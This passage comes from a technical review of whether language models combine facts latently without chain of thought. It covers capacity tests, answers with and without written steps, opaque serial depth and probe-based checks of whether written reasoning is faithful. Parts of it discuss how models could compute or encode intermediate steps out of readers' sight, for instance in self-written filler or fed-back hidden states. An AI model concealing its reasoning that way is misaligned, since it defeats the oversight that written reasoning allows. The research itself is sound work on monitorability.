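Several other results are consistent with recall. Sentences that named the friend did not help on their own. We would expect this if the other sentences taught a direct link from Halloway to Ashford, because when a sentence includes the friend's name, the model can predict the city from that name without learning the link. The model also got only 60% of two-hop questions right when it could answer the questions about both single facts, compared with 76% overall. If it inferred its answers, having both facts should raise its score. And it could name the friend or enemy only 60% of the time, although every two-hop question goes through one of them.

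These figures call for some caution. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the same model scores 99% on single facts overall, and a model might represent a friend well enough to look up her birth city without being able to spell her full name. The researchers suspect that the composed facts taught associations specific to each person, not a reusable way of combining facts. They could check this by keeping some composed facts about exposed people out of the pretraining text and testing the model on those.

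They also conclude that latent inference requires exposure to compositions. That holds for the nine kinds of added text they tried, but in the looped models and with the placeholder format, a fact can become usable without ever appearing in a composition.

### Using storage to detect recall

Recall takes far more memory than inference, and Johnston and colleagues turned this into a test. Suppose there are N people, each with R relations to other people. To specify one person out of N takes log2 N bits, so the methods need these amounts of storage:

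- Recall of every composed answer: N · R² · log2 N bits
- Two copies of the single facts, one for each hop: 2 · N · R · log2 N bits
- One copy that the model can use twice: N · R · log2 N bits

For 1,000 people and 17 relations, storing every two-hop answer takes about 2.9 million bits, storing two copies of the facts takes about 340,000, and storing one copy takes about 170,000. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a fully trained transformer stores about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, recall would take more than 1.4 million parameters, and two copies of the facts would take about 170,000. A model with 500,000 parameters that answers every question correctly therefore can't be using recall alone.

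Johnston and colleagues trained models of many sizes on data about 1,000 to 250,000 people. They used the probability each model gave to the right answers to calculate how much information it must hold under each possible method of answering. When models answered without writing out steps, assuming they stored each fact twice gave the best fit to a capacity of 2 bits per parameter.

They also produced models that relied on recall, in a version where each person had 4 relations instead of 17. This left far fewer distinct two-hop questions per single fact, but two-hop questions still appeared ten times as often overall as single-fact questions. Each two-hop question therefore appeared 10/4 = 2.5 times as often as each single fact, compared with about 0.6 times with 17 relations. The smallest models filled their capacity with two-hop answers and had no room for the single facts that inference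 requires. The amount they stored matched the prediction for recall, and they failed every kind of new question. They also did little better than chance on the single facts, so the single-fact check would have detected them.

Capacity measurements distinguished the models that inferred from those that recalled, but a more common method did not. Johnston and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the bridge from the hidden states, and these did no better on the models that inferred than on those that recalled. The capacity measurements are still rough. Their own figure for single facts was about 1.6 bits per parameter, and the trend was less consistent in deeper models. The calculation also assumes both a storage limit and a method of answering, and either assumption could be responsible for a poor fit.

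The test also cannot distinguish inference from recall in a model with spare capacity. The experiment with 100,000 people had 800,000 two-hop questions about the exposed half. At 17 bits each, enough to pick one answer from 131,072, storing every answer would take about 14 million bits. A model with 124 million parameters could hold about 250 million bits, more than enough to store them all.

### Longer chains and larger models

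Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. They found that the training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers needed grew linearly. Starting with shorter chains reduced the amount of data but didn't remove the problem. The growth in data may be partly because each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions. If every entity has 20 relations, 2,000 entities allow 800,000 two-hop questions but 320 million four-hop ones. On three-hop questions, Ye and colleagues again found that the model could manage an unpractised fact only in the first position.

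The results from small models predict a pattern that we can compare with the fine-tuning experiments on pretrained models. This comparison assumes that the real facts had already appeared in compositions during pretraining and that the invented test facts were new.

| Experiment | Nearest split | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, two invented facts | OO | Failure | Chance |
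| Balesni and colleagues, invented fact then real fact | OI | Success | About 20% correct |
| Feng and colleagues, invented home city then real language | OI | Success | Average rank 0.00 |
| Feng and colleagues, real city then invented mayor | IO | Failure | Average rank 1.80 (random: 9.5) |

Three of the four results fit the rule that a second-hop fact must have been practised. The exception is the invented mayors, which OLMo could often use as second hops without practice. In large models, the rule is therefore a tendency rather than a strict limit.

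There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to large models. Real facts aren't random and text states them in many ways, which gives a model regularities that the symbolic data lack. A long document may also mention two related facts close together, and the paper on the 100,000 people leaves open whether this could take the place of explicit compositions. Developers of large models also repeat most of their text far less than these experiments do, although a well-known fact may occur in thousands of documents. The model that Wang and colleagues trained had gone through its data about 23 times when it finished memorizing, and more than 1,000 times by the end of grokking. The model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* went through its data about 46,000 times.

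Ye and colleagues offer their findings as "preliminary guidance" for large models. But the small models do show that a standard transformer can learn latent two-hop inference, because they answer II questions correctly and can't be doing so by recalling the composed fact.

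## Comparing answers with and without chain of thought

Anyone can ask a model like GPT-4o the same question twice, once letting it write out the steps and once not, whereas few people can retrain it from scratch with chosen compositions left out. If a model answers "South Korea" to the Rihanna question only when it first writes that she was born in 1988, it knows both facts and can combine them, but apparently not without writing down the year.

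### What the two answers show together

| With written steps | Without them | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model can't combine the facts latently, does so unreliably, or is thrown off by the answer-only format |
| Right | Right | Latent inference, recall of the composed fact, a shortcut or a lucky guess |
| Wrong | Right | Recall, a shortcut or a guess, or latent inference with a slip in the written version |
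| Wrong | Wrong | A missing fact, a misread question, an error in the answer key, or a failure to combine the facts at all |

The top row is the most informative. If the model had stored a direct link from Rihanna to South Korea, it would probably have given the answer without any steps, so recall is unlikely to explain its success with them.

A correct answer both with and without chain of thought is only weak evidence of latent inference, because a recalled answer doesn't need steps either. A model that had memorized every composed fact in a test would score the same both ways. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, got 90.5% right either way. Kurtulush acknowledges that the models may have seen these questions in pretraining, in which case the equal scores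 don't show that the answers are easy to work out in one pass.

A model can also get the same total score with and without chain of thought while getting different questions right. Of the 800 science questions, Qwen got 39 right only with written steps and another 39 only without them. Experimenters therefore need to compare the two answers to each question.

A wrong answer with written steps also doesn't prove that a fact is missing, because a model can do worse when it reasons first. On a programming test, the same model solved 74.4% of the problems when it answered directly and 45.7% when it reasoned first.

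### The gap on SOCRATES

In Yang and colleagues' comparison on SOCRATES, GPT-4o scored 92.8% with chain of thought and 7.6% without it. It failed with chain of thought on almost no questions that it answered correctly without it. If both scores covered the same questions, GPT-4o answered about 7.6% correctly both ways and about 85% only with chain of thought, and missed about 7% both ways.

In the single-fact check, GPT-4o had already answered correctly about both facts behind each question. Its high score with written steps shows that it could also interpret the often odd two-hop wording and use the facts in the right order. Misread questions can therefore account for only a small part of the failures without written steps.

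The lack of questions solved only without steps might suggest that the latent successes rest on the same facts as the written ones. It is weak evidence, though. Even if the two kinds of success were unrelated, only

0.076 × 0.072 ≈ 0.5%

of the questions would fall in that group, or about 30 of GPT-4o's roughly 5,800.

When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, the kind of bridge made little difference to its score. Without written steps, it did well when the bridge was a country and badly when it was a year. So the year questions become hard when the model has to use the year without writing it. Obscure facts or strange wording can't be the only cause, since either would also have lowered the score with written steps.

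### The gap in models from 2024 and 2025

Balesni and colleagues compared answers with and without chain of thought on real facts before testing invented ones. The models they list range from early-2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 to GPT-4.1 from April 2025. For each model, they drew 1,500 questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" They applied the single-fact check and the guess filter.

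The models did better with chain of thought than without it, although the gap may be shrinking as models grow. Balesni and colleagues don't take a shrinking gap as evidence of better latent inference, because the models may have memorized some of the answers from pretraining text. A larger model has memorized more composed facts and may also be better at combining separate facts, and either change would narrow the gap.

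### Keeping steps out of the reply

The comparison only works if the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Yang and colleagues gave the models a sentence with a blank and told them to write only what belonged there. Balesni and colleagues asked for "a single noun phrase, without any reasoning". Models don't always follow such instructions, so experimenters also have to check the replies.

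The rule for unusable cases removes replies such as "1954, so Linus Pauling". It also removes lists of candidates, since a list that includes Pauling shows only that the model narrowed down the possibilities. A rule that discards every reply containing the bridge may also discard some genuine latent answers, such as "Linus Pauling (1954)", where the year comes too late to have helped.

These checks cover only the text the experimenter receives. Balesni and colleagues left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series because they couldn't always suppress the hidden reasoning steps. Detkov and colleagues tested their models with reasoning switched off. Gemini 3 Pro has no such switch, so in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt put 20 solved examples in the prompt, which made the model reason far less often.

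Preventing a model from writing out its steps can also make it look less capable than it is. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to add two numbers it had to recall, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. It got 64.7% right when the prompt gave the question once with no examples, and 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. Both tests used the same facts and banned written steps, so the lower score partly reflects the prompt.

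### Short replies and filler tokens

Some experimenters limit the length of the reply instead. Kurtulush allowed 32 tokens for most tests without chain of thought and 2,048 with it. Kurtulush notes that a model makes *m* forward passes to write *m* tokens, so a short limit doesn't restrict the model to one pass. It only takes away the room to write out reasoning and read it back.

On a two-hop question, twenty tokens are enough for a model to write the bridge, "1954", before the answer, "Linus Pauling", so experimenters still need to check the output for the bridge. The name alone may also take several forward passes. Once the model has written "Linus", it reads that word as input and can easily predict "Pauling", so the latent part of the task is producing the first token of the answer. Balesni and colleagues avoided this complication by giving their invented couples names that were single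 tokens for Llama 3.

Filler tokens let the model do more computation before it answers, without letting it write out intermediate steps. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, and the model then had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
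| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler numbers are the same for every question, so their text can't contain the bridge entity. But the model computes hidden states at each number, and these states can use information from the question. The final token can then use information from those states. The layers still run in one direction, so filler doesn't let a result from layer 20 return to layer 10, but it does allow more parallel work. For example, the model might attempt the same lookup at several tokens and combine the results. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler did.

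An answer given after filler still counts as latent because the experimenter chooses the filler. If the model wrote its own string of numbers or dots, it could in principle encode the bridge entity in them.

The improvement could be a sign of inference, since a stored direct link should need little extra computation. But filler might also help a model retrieve a weakly stored fact, which could be the composed one. Testing filler on single-fact questions that the model often gets wrong would show how much of the gain comes from better retrieval.

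### A limit on unwritten computation

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest serial computation a model could carry out without writing anything readable. They break the network into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and look for the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run side by side don't lengthen the chain. In an ordinary language model, the chain ends when it reaches a token, because a person can read the token. The length of this chain is the model's opaque serial depth.

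Suppose a unit in the network multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds up the results. The four multiplications can happen at once, in one step. The additions take two steps, because the network can add the products in pairs and then add the two sums. The depth is therefore 3, although the unit performs seven operations. In general, adding *n* numbers takes about log2 *n* steps.

For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most

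11,322 + 20 · log2 T,

where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. At the longest sequence the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. The figure for the 1-billion-parameter version is 4,490.

The formula also shows that filler adds little depth. Lengthening a prompt from 100 to 400 tokens quadruples the number of positions where the network can compute but raises the bound by only 20 × 2 = 40 steps, or about 0.3%. Greenblatt didn't test Gemma, but in any standard transformer the depth grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length.

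These figures are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and searching through all possible circuits isn't feasible. The researchers' automatic calculator gives a looser upper bound of 14,856 for the 27-billion-parameter model, about 27% more than their calculation by hand, because it misses some ways of merging operations.

If a task needs more sequential steps than the bound allows, the model must write some of them down. If it needs fewer, the model may still be unable to do it. The bound depends only on the architecture, so Gemma has the same bound before training, when it stores no facts, as it does afterwards. The bound also can't distinguish recall, which takes one lookup, from two-hop inference, which takes two, because the small models in the previous section fitted two lookups into eight layers.

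In Greenblatt's tests, models could look up two facts in parallel and add them, but did much worse when they had to use the sum for another lookup. Opus 4.5 gave the sum of two remembered numbers correctly 85.7% of the time, but named the element with that sum as its atomic number only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two sets of questions differ slightly because only the sum questions included atomic numbers among the facts to add, but those sums were about as hard as the others.

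The bound on the depth of hidden computation would be far higher for a model that feeds its last hidden state back in as input instead of choosing a word. If nobody can read those states, the hidden depth grows in proportion to the number of times the model feeds one back. Banning written steps would then no longer limit the computation to a single forward pass, and an answer without them could come from a very long hidden chain of reasoning.

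### Longer chains in recent models

Measurements from 2026 show that models can solve some longer chains latently, though the measurements vary in how well they guard against recall. Greenblatt guarded against it by combining subjects that are unlikely to appear together. In one three-hop question, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named the state flower of the Nth US state to join the Union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. All the models he tested were at or near chance on four hops. Newer releases weren't always better, as Opus 4 outperformed the later Opus 4.5.

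Detkov and colleagues separate recall from composition more directly with their invented-name control condition. In that condition, the models still composed at least 94% of three-fact chains, but on six-fact chains Kimi solved 29%, and DeepSeek and Nemotron Ultra performed at chance. When the prompt gave the facts with the real names, these three models solved 36–71% of the six-fact chains.

Real names therefore help a lot, but perhaps not by helping the models combine the two facts. With the 16 decoy chains, each prompt offered 17 possible answers, so guessing at random would be right about 6% of the time. A model that vaguely associates the first entity with the last could pick the right answer far more often without following the chain. Experimenters could test this by choosing decoys whose answers are more closely associated with the first entity than the correct answer is.

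*Think Fast* (2026), which measures what models can do without chain of thought, reports a normalized accuracy above 50% for Claude Opus 4.7 at five and six hops. This is a large advance if a hop means the same thing as in Greenblatt's test, but the number of hops is a poor measure of difficulty. Opus 4.5 solved more than 75% of four-hop questions when Greenblatt put a lookup table for each hop in the prompt and repeated the problem. Success on a long chain shows that a model is combining stored facts only if it has to retrieve each link from memory and can't recall or guess the final answer.

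### Whether the written steps show the route

The written steps may not describe how the model reached its answer, because it could recall the composed fact and then write plausible steps that lead to it. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by comparing the bridge that a model writes with the bridge that a probe (a small trained classifier) finds in the model's hidden states.

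One of their questions asks for the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse. The expected bridge is Justin Bieber, and the answer is Pattie Mallette. The researchers trained the probe on single-fact questions and applied it to the hidden state at the end of Hailey Bieber's name, in the question and in the first written step. They counted the bridge as present if the probe identified Justin Bieber in either place.

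| Model | Stated and found | Found but not stated | Stated but not found | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 17.5% | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.1% | 0.1% | 42.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.4% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 29.3% |

The last column includes cases where the written steps name a different bridge and the probe finds that one too. If the probe doesn't find it, the case counts as "stated but not found". By this measure, the text and the probe agree in only 46–57% of cases.

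Hong and colleagues suggest that when the probe doesn't find the stated bridge, the model reached its answer by a shortcut. The shortcut can't always be recall of the correct composed fact, because some of these answers were wrong. For Gemma, the probe didn't find the stated bridge on 54.3% of questions, but the model answered only 32.9% of all questions correctly. So on at least 21.4% of all questions, the probe didn't find the bridge and the answer was wrong. That is about two-fifths of the cases where the probe didn't find the bridge. The shares for Llama and Qwen are similar.

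The probe may also be applied at the wrong token. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* found that a model can retrieve a fact learned in fine-tuning either at the entity's name or only at the last token before it answers. If the model retrieves Justin Bieber just before writing his name, a probe at the end of "Hailey Bieber" won't detect him. The model can still use the bridge in its next step, because it reads the written name as input. So a probe's failure to detect a stated bridge doesn't show that the written reasoning is false.

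This also affects the remedy Hong and colleagues tried. They trained the models further on replies in which the text and the probe agreed, and Qwen's agreement score rose from 0.51 to 0.71 while its accuracy barely changed. Another training method mainly made Qwen stop stating bridges that the probe hadn't found. They interpret this as more honest reporting, but where the probe was wrong, the training would have taught Qwen to leave out a step it had used.

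Changing the written steps would be a more direct test. Hong and colleagues did this for multiplication by altering an intermediate product in the model's working and checking whether the final sum changed to match. For the Johansson question, an experimenter could replace "1984" with "1988" in the written steps and let the model continue. If the model then answers "South Korea", it is using the written year. If it still answers "United States", it may be recalling the answer, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

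## Looking for the intermediate answer in hidden states

A model's written steps may not describe how it reached its answer, and a one-name reply contains no steps, so researchers can look for the intermediate answer in the model's hidden states. To infer which country hosted the Olympics in Johansson's birth year, a model has to represent 1984 before it can look up the host, while a model with a direct link from the question to "United States" can answer without representing the year. A trace of the bridge entity, here 1984, before the answer is therefore evidence of latent inference.

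Finding Johansson's birth year in a model's hidden states is not conclusive evidence of two-hop inference, because a model that processes her name may retrieve many facts about her, including her birth year, whatever the question asks. Researchers also need a tool that can detect that year, 1984, in a vector of several thousand numbers.

### Three tools

The simplest tool is the logit lens. A language model normally applies its output layer only after the last of its other layers, to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same output layer to a hidden state from earlier in the network. For a token w and a hidden state h,

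score(w) = log softmax(LayerNorm(h) · U)_w.

LayerNorm rescales h, the matrix U maps the result to one number per token, and softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. A token's score is the natural log of its probability, so if the probability of "John" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 between two layers, its score rises from −9.2 to −4.6. The lens scores only single tokens, so researchers can use it to look for "John" but not for "John Lennon".

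Shalev and colleagues applied the lens to the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B as it processed their question about the first letter of a banana's colour. The scores of several colours rose after the middle of the network, then began to fall at around layer 30, where letters overtook them. On the celebrity questions, the middle layers' scores for countries predicted the final scores better than their scores for the possible answers did. Latent inference predicts that the intermediate answer will be available first, as these results suggest, but the evidence is again only correlational.

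Patchscopes copies a hidden state into a different prompt to have the model express the state's content in words. Biran and colleagues used a prompt that begins "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", continues with similar entries for Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with "x". They replaced the hidden state at "x" with one from a two-hop question and let the model continue. If the model wrote "John Lennon" when given a state from the question about *Imagine*, they counted the bridge as found. Patchscopes can produce a full name and detect information in a form that the output layer can't decode.

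The third tool, a linear probe, is a small classifier trained on hidden states with known labels. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one at each layer to predict the right option in multiple-choice questions. They tested it on held-out questions and compared its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common option. For a two-hop question, the label is the bridge, such as Justin Bieber. If the training data include Hailey Bieber's name, the probe may learn to connect her with Justin Bieber even if the model has not yet done so. Researchers therefore need to test the probe on head entities absent from its training data.

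### A score for each hop

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, and some of them later built SOCRATES. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 on their dataset, TwoHopFact, which has 45,595 questions of 52 types. One question is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother is Lula.

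For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score of "Stevie". Then they changed the prompt so that it no longer described Stevie Wonder and checked whether the score fell. In one version they changed the song to "Thriller", and in the other they kept the song but changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the score depended only on the song title, changing the relation would not systematically affect it.

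For the second hop, they measured how closely the model's output for the two-hop question matched its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2).

Here p2 and p1 are the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token after the two-hop and one-hop prompts. H is the cross-entropy, which is higher when one set of probabilities predicts the other less well. The measure doesn't require a correct answer. A model that has learned the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother should give the same wrong name after both prompts.

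The researchers then changed the hidden state slightly in the direction that most increases the score of "Stevie":

h(α) = h + α · ∇score("Stevie").

If consistency rose as α increased from zero, they counted the second hop as a success. The table gives the share of successes at the best layer. By chance, each share would be 50%.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
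| First hop, different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

These shares overstate the effect because chance alone would give 50%. If a share s of the questions always shows the effect and the rest go either way at random, the success rate is s + (1 − s)/2. A 71% success rate for the first hop therefore means that s is 42%, compared with 28% for the second hop in the same model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, s is 56% for the first hop and 22% for the second. The evidence is thus stronger for the first hop, and only the first-hop result improved with model size.

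For the smallest model, both hops succeeded on the same question in up to 46% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The hops' separate success rates of 71% and 64% would produce about 45% even if the two successes were unrelated (0.71 × 0.64), so the 46% doesn't show that the model uses the bridge more on questions where it represents the bridge more clearly.

These averages combine question types with very different rates. When the question described a country by its national anthem and asked for the president, the first-hop rate with a different anthem was 92% to 100%, and the second-hop rate was 82% to 89%. Up to 23% of the question types passed a strict threshold for both hops together.

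It also matters which layer a result comes from. In the smallest model, the 71% came from the last layer, where the score of "Stevie" is the probability that "Stevie" is the next word, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". A hidden state there can't affect the answer, because later tokens only receive information from earlier layers. The second-hop rate peaked one layer before, which leaves a single layer to look up the mother. The test with a different relation is more useful evidence, since it peaked at layer 20 of 32. Yang and colleagues also point out that they followed only one possible route, one layer at a time, so they may have underestimated how often the models made the inference.

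### A bridge that arrives too late

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find where each hop occurs. They wrote 82,020 questions and tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their filters, unlike those in SOCRATES, keeps the head entity and drops the first relation. A model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may link the song directly to her, so they removed the two-hop question for that model.

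They examined two tokens, the end of the head entity ("Imagine") and the end of the question ("is"). In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, a correct answer typically formed as follows:

1. At "Imagine", Patchscopes first found the bridge, John Lennon, at about layer 8.
2. Information passed from "Imagine" to "is" at about layer 15. The researchers detected this partly by blocking attention between the two tokens and checking whether the answer changed.
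3. At "is", Patchscopes first found the answer, Yoko Ono, at about layer 17.
4. At about layer 33, the layer's own update to the hidden state began to favour the answer's first token over every other token.

These numbers are averages over the questions for which each method found something. Patchscopes found the bridge at the head entity in 49% of the correct cases and the answer at the last token in 71%.

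The logit lens would have missed most of these early traces. Patchscopes could find the bridge in hidden states from early layers when it inserted them at a suitable layer of the second prompt. With states from late layers, it almost always failed unless it inserted them after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. This may explain why the lens score in the TwoHopFact test peaked so late.

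But Patchscopes can also make the bridge appear too early. It runs the copied hidden state through the model's remaining layers on the second prompt, and those layers may retrieve facts themselves. A state that contains only "performer of *Imagine*" could become "John Lennon" during this second run. Patchscopes may therefore show the bridge at an earlier layer than the one where it would appear when the model processes the original question.

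Biran and colleagues suggest that when a model knows each fact but fails the two-hop question, it has identified John Lennon too late, and the remaining layers may not store the fact about Yoko Ono. They tested this with back-patching, in which they recorded a hidden state at one layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the state at the same token in an earlier layer. The state could then pass through some layers a second time, rather like in a looped model.

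The table compares correct answers with failures in which the model knew both single facts. The last column gives the share of failures that back-patching at the last token repaired.

| Model | Bridge found, correct | Bridge found, failed | Mean layer, correct | Mean layer, failed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
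| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

The repairs show that the models had the information they needed in many of the failed cases. But the timing only weakly supports the idea that they failed because the bridge appeared too late. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared three layers later in failures than in successes, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

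A few of the repairs may also be luck, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any combination of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 combinations. Inserting hidden states from unrelated questions would show how many. Luck is unlikely to explain all of them, because in Llama 2 13B the repairs at the last token came mostly from copying hidden states from upper layers into lower ones, as the explanation predicts. At the head entity, the repairs came mostly from lower layers, which Biran and colleagues think gave the model a better chance at the first hop. Some of the failures may therefore have begun before the second hop.

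Nobody could use back-patching in this form to improve a model's answers, because it requires knowing which combination of layers will work.

### Country and year bridges

Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to SOCRATES questions to see whether the bridge appears more often for the question types that models answer well. They used Mistral 7B, an open model, and kept only the questions for which it could recall both single facts. They took hidden states from the end of the bridge's description, such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", and inserted them into another prompt. The model named the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

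This matches the much higher latent composability of the country questions and suggests that models fail on year questions partly because they don't form a clear representation of the year. That would be a problem with the first hop, although the models can state the same years when asked directly.

Patchscopes may also be better at detecting countries than years. Biran and colleagues' prompt gives a country, an actor and a company as examples, and a model that continues this pattern is more likely to name a country than a year. If the test on SOCRATES used a similar prompt, it would have missed some years that were encoded in the hidden states. Researchers could measure this bias by applying Patchscopes to hidden states from sentences that explicitly state the year or the country. If it detects "Japan" much more reliably than "1984" in those sentences, part of the difference on SOCRATES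 comes from the tool.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model works through a chain of facts in order, the bridge should become readable at an earlier layer than the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* tests this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using only the MQuAKE questions for which the model got both the full question and every single fact right. It compares the first layer where Patchscopes finds the first bridge at the end of the head entity with the first layer where it finds the final answer at the last token.

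| Model | Hops | First bridge, mean layer | Final answer, mean layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

The average order reverses only for Llama 3 on four-hop questions, but individual questions vary much more. When Patchscopes found both the first bridge and the answer in Llama 3, the answer appeared strictly before the bridge in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

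Some of these reversals are probably noise. When Patchscopes reads an early layer, the model may write almost anything, including a common name that happens to be the answer. If longer chains end in a well-known country or city more often, they would also produce more of these chance matches. The researchers tried to remove them by discarding the 90% of outputs that least resembled the question. The average order for four-hop questions in Llama 3 was still reversed, so chance matches are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

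The paper's own explanation is that the lower layers recall many facts at once, with different strengths, and that attention in the upper layers then selects the answer. Recall happens at several tokens, so the last token can bring up the answer before the model has found every bridge. For a two-hop question, the probability of the answer is roughly

P(e3) ≈ P(chain) · P(e2 | e1, r1) · P(e3 | e2, r2) + P(direct) · P(e3 | direct) + other routes.

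In this account, the first term represents two-hop inference, and the second represents recall of the composed fact and shortcuts. Experiments that find the intermediate answer (the bridge) first therefore identify the most probable route, while other routes contribute at the same time. This account resembles the idea of many weak associations.

The researchers also tested whether the early answer matters by corrupting hidden states with noise and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the last tokens lowered this probability more than corrupting the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the one model where the early answer came first on average, corrupting the last tokens lowered it much less than corrupting the head entity, so the early answer had little influence there.

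These results count against treating the order of appearance as proof of a two-step lookup, but they are weaker evidence against latent inference itself. The paper describes no filter for guessable questions, so some early answers may be guesses from the wording of the question, which would need no bridge. The failures that back-patching repairs don't help to choose between the accounts. According to *Layer-Order Inversion*, inserting a later state into an earlier layer strengthens the early recall of the answer, so both accounts predict that back-patching will repair some failures.

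### Correct answers with and without a trace

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer in Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, on examples where the model got each step and the whole task right. At every layer they ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary by score and noted the rank of the intermediate answer's first token. Their measure of the trace is the reciprocal of the best rank it reached at any layer and at any token of the question:

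trace = 1 / best rank.

A trace of 1 means that the intermediate answer ranked first somewhere, and a trace of 0.1 means that its best rank was tenth. Some tasks can be solved in two ways. To add 100 to 922 and double the result, a model can add first and get 1,022, or double first and get 1,844. The researchers counted either number as an intermediate answer.

The intermediate answer left a clear trace in almost every example of the Spanish opposites task and in almost none of the examples about film directors' birth years. Adding 10 and doubling produced a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling, so the form of the task alone did not determine the pattern. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model has two mechanisms, one that computes the intermediate answer and one that goes directly from input to output.

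The division between strong and weak traces is real, but the scale exaggerates it. 82% of traces are either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, and the share is between 77% and 85% in four other models. A trace of at least 0.5 means a best rank of first or second, and a trace below 0.1 means eleventh or lower. Only ranks three to ten lie in between, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. An intermediate answer that reached rank 50 would have a trace of 0.02 and count as absent, although it ranked above more than 99.9% of the vocabulary. The weak group may therefore include many partial representations.

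The trace was only weakly related to success. Across tasks, its average strength accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). Within individual tasks, the researchers often found a clear trace in failures too.

The trace was more closely related to the geometry of the model's vocabulary. Each token has an input vector, which enters the first layer, and an output vector, which the output layer uses to score it. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a single fixed vector v leads from the inputs of a task to its answers:

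output vector of the answer ≈ input vector of the question + v.

They fitted this on 100 examples of each task and used the rest to check how closely the predicted direction matched the real one. Tasks with a better fit showed a weaker trace of the intermediate answer (r² = 0.65). A model may therefore answer directly when training has arranged the inputs and answers so that a simple shift connects them.

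Only 12 of the 18 tasks had enough correct answers to include, so both correlations are uncertain. If the 12 tasks are independent, the 95% interval for the geometry correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the one for accuracy from 0 to about 0.7. These intervals overlap too much to tell from this model alone which relationship is stronger. The average r² for geometry across all the models was 0.66, which is reassuring, although the models were tested on similar tasks. That average fell to 0.30 when a version of Patchscopes replaced the logit lens.

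The fit may also be good because a task's answers resemble each other. Birth years have similar output vectors, so a fixed shift could land near the right one for any film. Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2", and the analysis covers only the first token. A model could get the decade from the style of the film's title or from when the film came out, without using the director. It might then retrieve the director in the next forward pass to choose the last digit. The missing trace therefore shows only that the lens didn't find the director before the model wrote the decade, not that the model never used the director.

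### Unused bridges and missed bridges

Researchers may be able to read the bridge in a model's hidden states even when it has no effect on the answer, as Ye and colleagues found in small models during memorization. Results for the large models are similar. Using Patchscopes, researchers found the bridge in 56% of the cases Llama 2 7B answered correctly and 41% of those it got wrong. For Llama 3 8B, there was no difference between the two rates.

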